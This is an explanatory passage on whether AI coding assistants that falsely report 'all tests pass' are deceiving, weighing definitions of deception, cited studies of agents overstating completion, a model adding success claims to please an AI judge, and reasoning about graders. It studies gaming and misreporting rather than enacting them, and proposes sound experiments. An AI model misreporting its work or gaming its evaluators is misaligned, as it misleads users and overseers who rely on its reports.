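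A coding assistant that reports "all tests pass" without running the tests could have acquired this habit in at least two ways. Raters may have read its reports without checking what it had done, believed "all tests pass" and scored it higher than "I haven't run the tests", so training strengthened the false report. Alternatively, the assistant may have learned the phrase from programmers who often write it after changing code. In that case, later training never favoured the phrase, and the assistant writes it because it is what usually comes next.

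| Definition | Rewarded because raters believed it | Only copied from human text |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Only if the assistant intended the user's mistake | Only if the assistant intended the user's mistake |
| Searcy and Nowicki | Yes, if the assistant benefits | Yes, if the assistant benefits |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Yes | No |
| Birch | Yes | No |

The first two definitions don't distinguish between the histories, because they depend on what the assistant intends or gains now. Artiga and Paternotte's definition does, because misleading raters explains the habit only in the first history. Birch's definition also distinguishes them. The user accepts the code because this is usually sensible when tests have passed, and in the first history, training kept the false report because people react to it this way. The formal definition in *AI Deception* doesn't mention history either,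 but the paper's additional tests might separate the two cases, since a phrase that was only copied shouldn't become more common when it brings a larger gain.

In a third possible history, raters rewarded "all tests pass" almost entirely when the tests had run and passed. Training could then have strengthened the phrase so broadly that the assistant also used it when no tests had run. The false report would be a side effect of rewarding true ones, much like the capuchin's mistaken alarm at the peccary. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, it would not be deceptive, even though the phrase had been rewarded.

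In real cases, pretraining and reward probably both contribute, since reinforcement learning can only amplify tendencies that the AI model already has. Suppose that in 100 runs without tests, an assistant writes the phrase 10 times after pretraining and 40 times after raters have rewarded it. The reward for misleading raters then explains about three-quarters of the 40 false reports, but nobody can tell which ones.

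Counting false reports in finished products can measure how common they are, but it can't settle which history is right. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of the commands they had run. One count combined three faults: claiming that tests passed when none had run, not mentioning a destructive command, and saying almost nothing after editing files. Gemini CLI had one of these faults in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the other agents had none. These results suggest that the false report in the example is uncommon.

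The errors tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports contradicted the records, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. Random mistakes would sometimes make the work sound worse than it was. But copying what programmers write could produce the same bias, if they write far more often about tests that pass than about tests they never ran.

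The best evidence would come from training. Developers could measure how often the assistant makes the false report before and after reinforcement learning. If the rate doesn't rise, copying is the better explanation. They could also take only the runs in which the assistant skipped the tests, and compare the scores of reports that claimed success with those of reports that admitted the tests weren't run. Higher scores for the false reports would support the first history, and no difference would support the second or third.

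As with invented references, developers could then test the cause by training two copies of the assistant, one with raters who see only its reports and one with raters who also see which commands it ran. Wen and colleagues used similar reasoning in their control, which rewarded correct work instead of work that seemed correct. Developers could test for copying by removing statements about passing tests from the human text and repeating the pretraining, though this would be expensive.

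Yang and colleagues describe how training led Qwen-AgentWorld, an AI system that predicts what software tools will return, to add statements that a task had succeeded. These statements raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. Training can also produce much more honest reports. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites a document from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of failing coding sessions 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't identify which change in training made the difference.

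### Reasoning about an audience

Unlike an orchid, an AI system can reason about who will receive its signal. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. If a coding assistant writes in its reasoning that the user will see only the summary, and therefore falsely claims that the tests passed, it is acting on a prediction of what the user will believe. This is closer to a poker player's bluff than to an orchid's scent, and it might meet even the traditional definition of deception.

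Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why an AI model did something. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to reason in. Some of the reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, but much more often it justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. The models hadn't written out their reasoning during training, so they may have added at least some of these justifications to habits they already had.

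Researchers could test this with Smith and colleagues' method of changing what an AI model has reason to believe. In half of the runs, they could tell the coding assistant that the user will receive a full log of its commands. If it makes the false report as often in those runs as in the others, that suggests a habit. If it makes the report less often, it may be taking the user's knowledge into account, or it may have learned in training that honest reports score better when someone mentions a log. The second explanation would be less likely if false reports also became less frequent when the user could find out in a less familiar way, such as from a colleague watching the screen.

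Looking inside the AI model may not settle the question either. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and one detection method identified those programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried that method on their own models' wrong work, it did little better than chance. Those models may not have represented their work as wrong, or they may have done so in a way the method couldn't detect.

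### Sentences with no history

An early spider orchid attracts bees with a blend of compounds much like the blends that attracted bees to its ancestors. But a coding assistant can write "all 37 billing tests pass after the time-zone fix", which no person or AI model may have written before. If so, training can't have strengthened that exact sentence, though it may have strengthened a tendency that produced it, just as selection may have kept a *Photuris* female's general rule for timing her flashes.

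Whether the new sentence is deceptive then depends on how we describe the tendency that produced it. If training strengthened a tendency to claim that tests passed when none had run, because raters believed the claim, the tendency's function is clearly to mislead. If training strengthened a broader tendency to write whatever readers rate highly, that tendency also produces honest answers, and misleading people is only one of the ways it earns high ratings.

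Researchers can roughly gauge how broad a tendency is by testing an AI model on tasks unlike those in its training. After the training for user satisfaction that Liang and colleagues studied, misleading but true statements became 57.8% more frequent in the shopping scenarios, 7.9% more frequent in a broader set of advice tasks, and 4.1% more frequent on political questions. Most of the effect was therefore specific to shopping, but some carried over. When such a model misleads someone about politics, part of the explanation may be that it earned high ratings by misleading shoppers.
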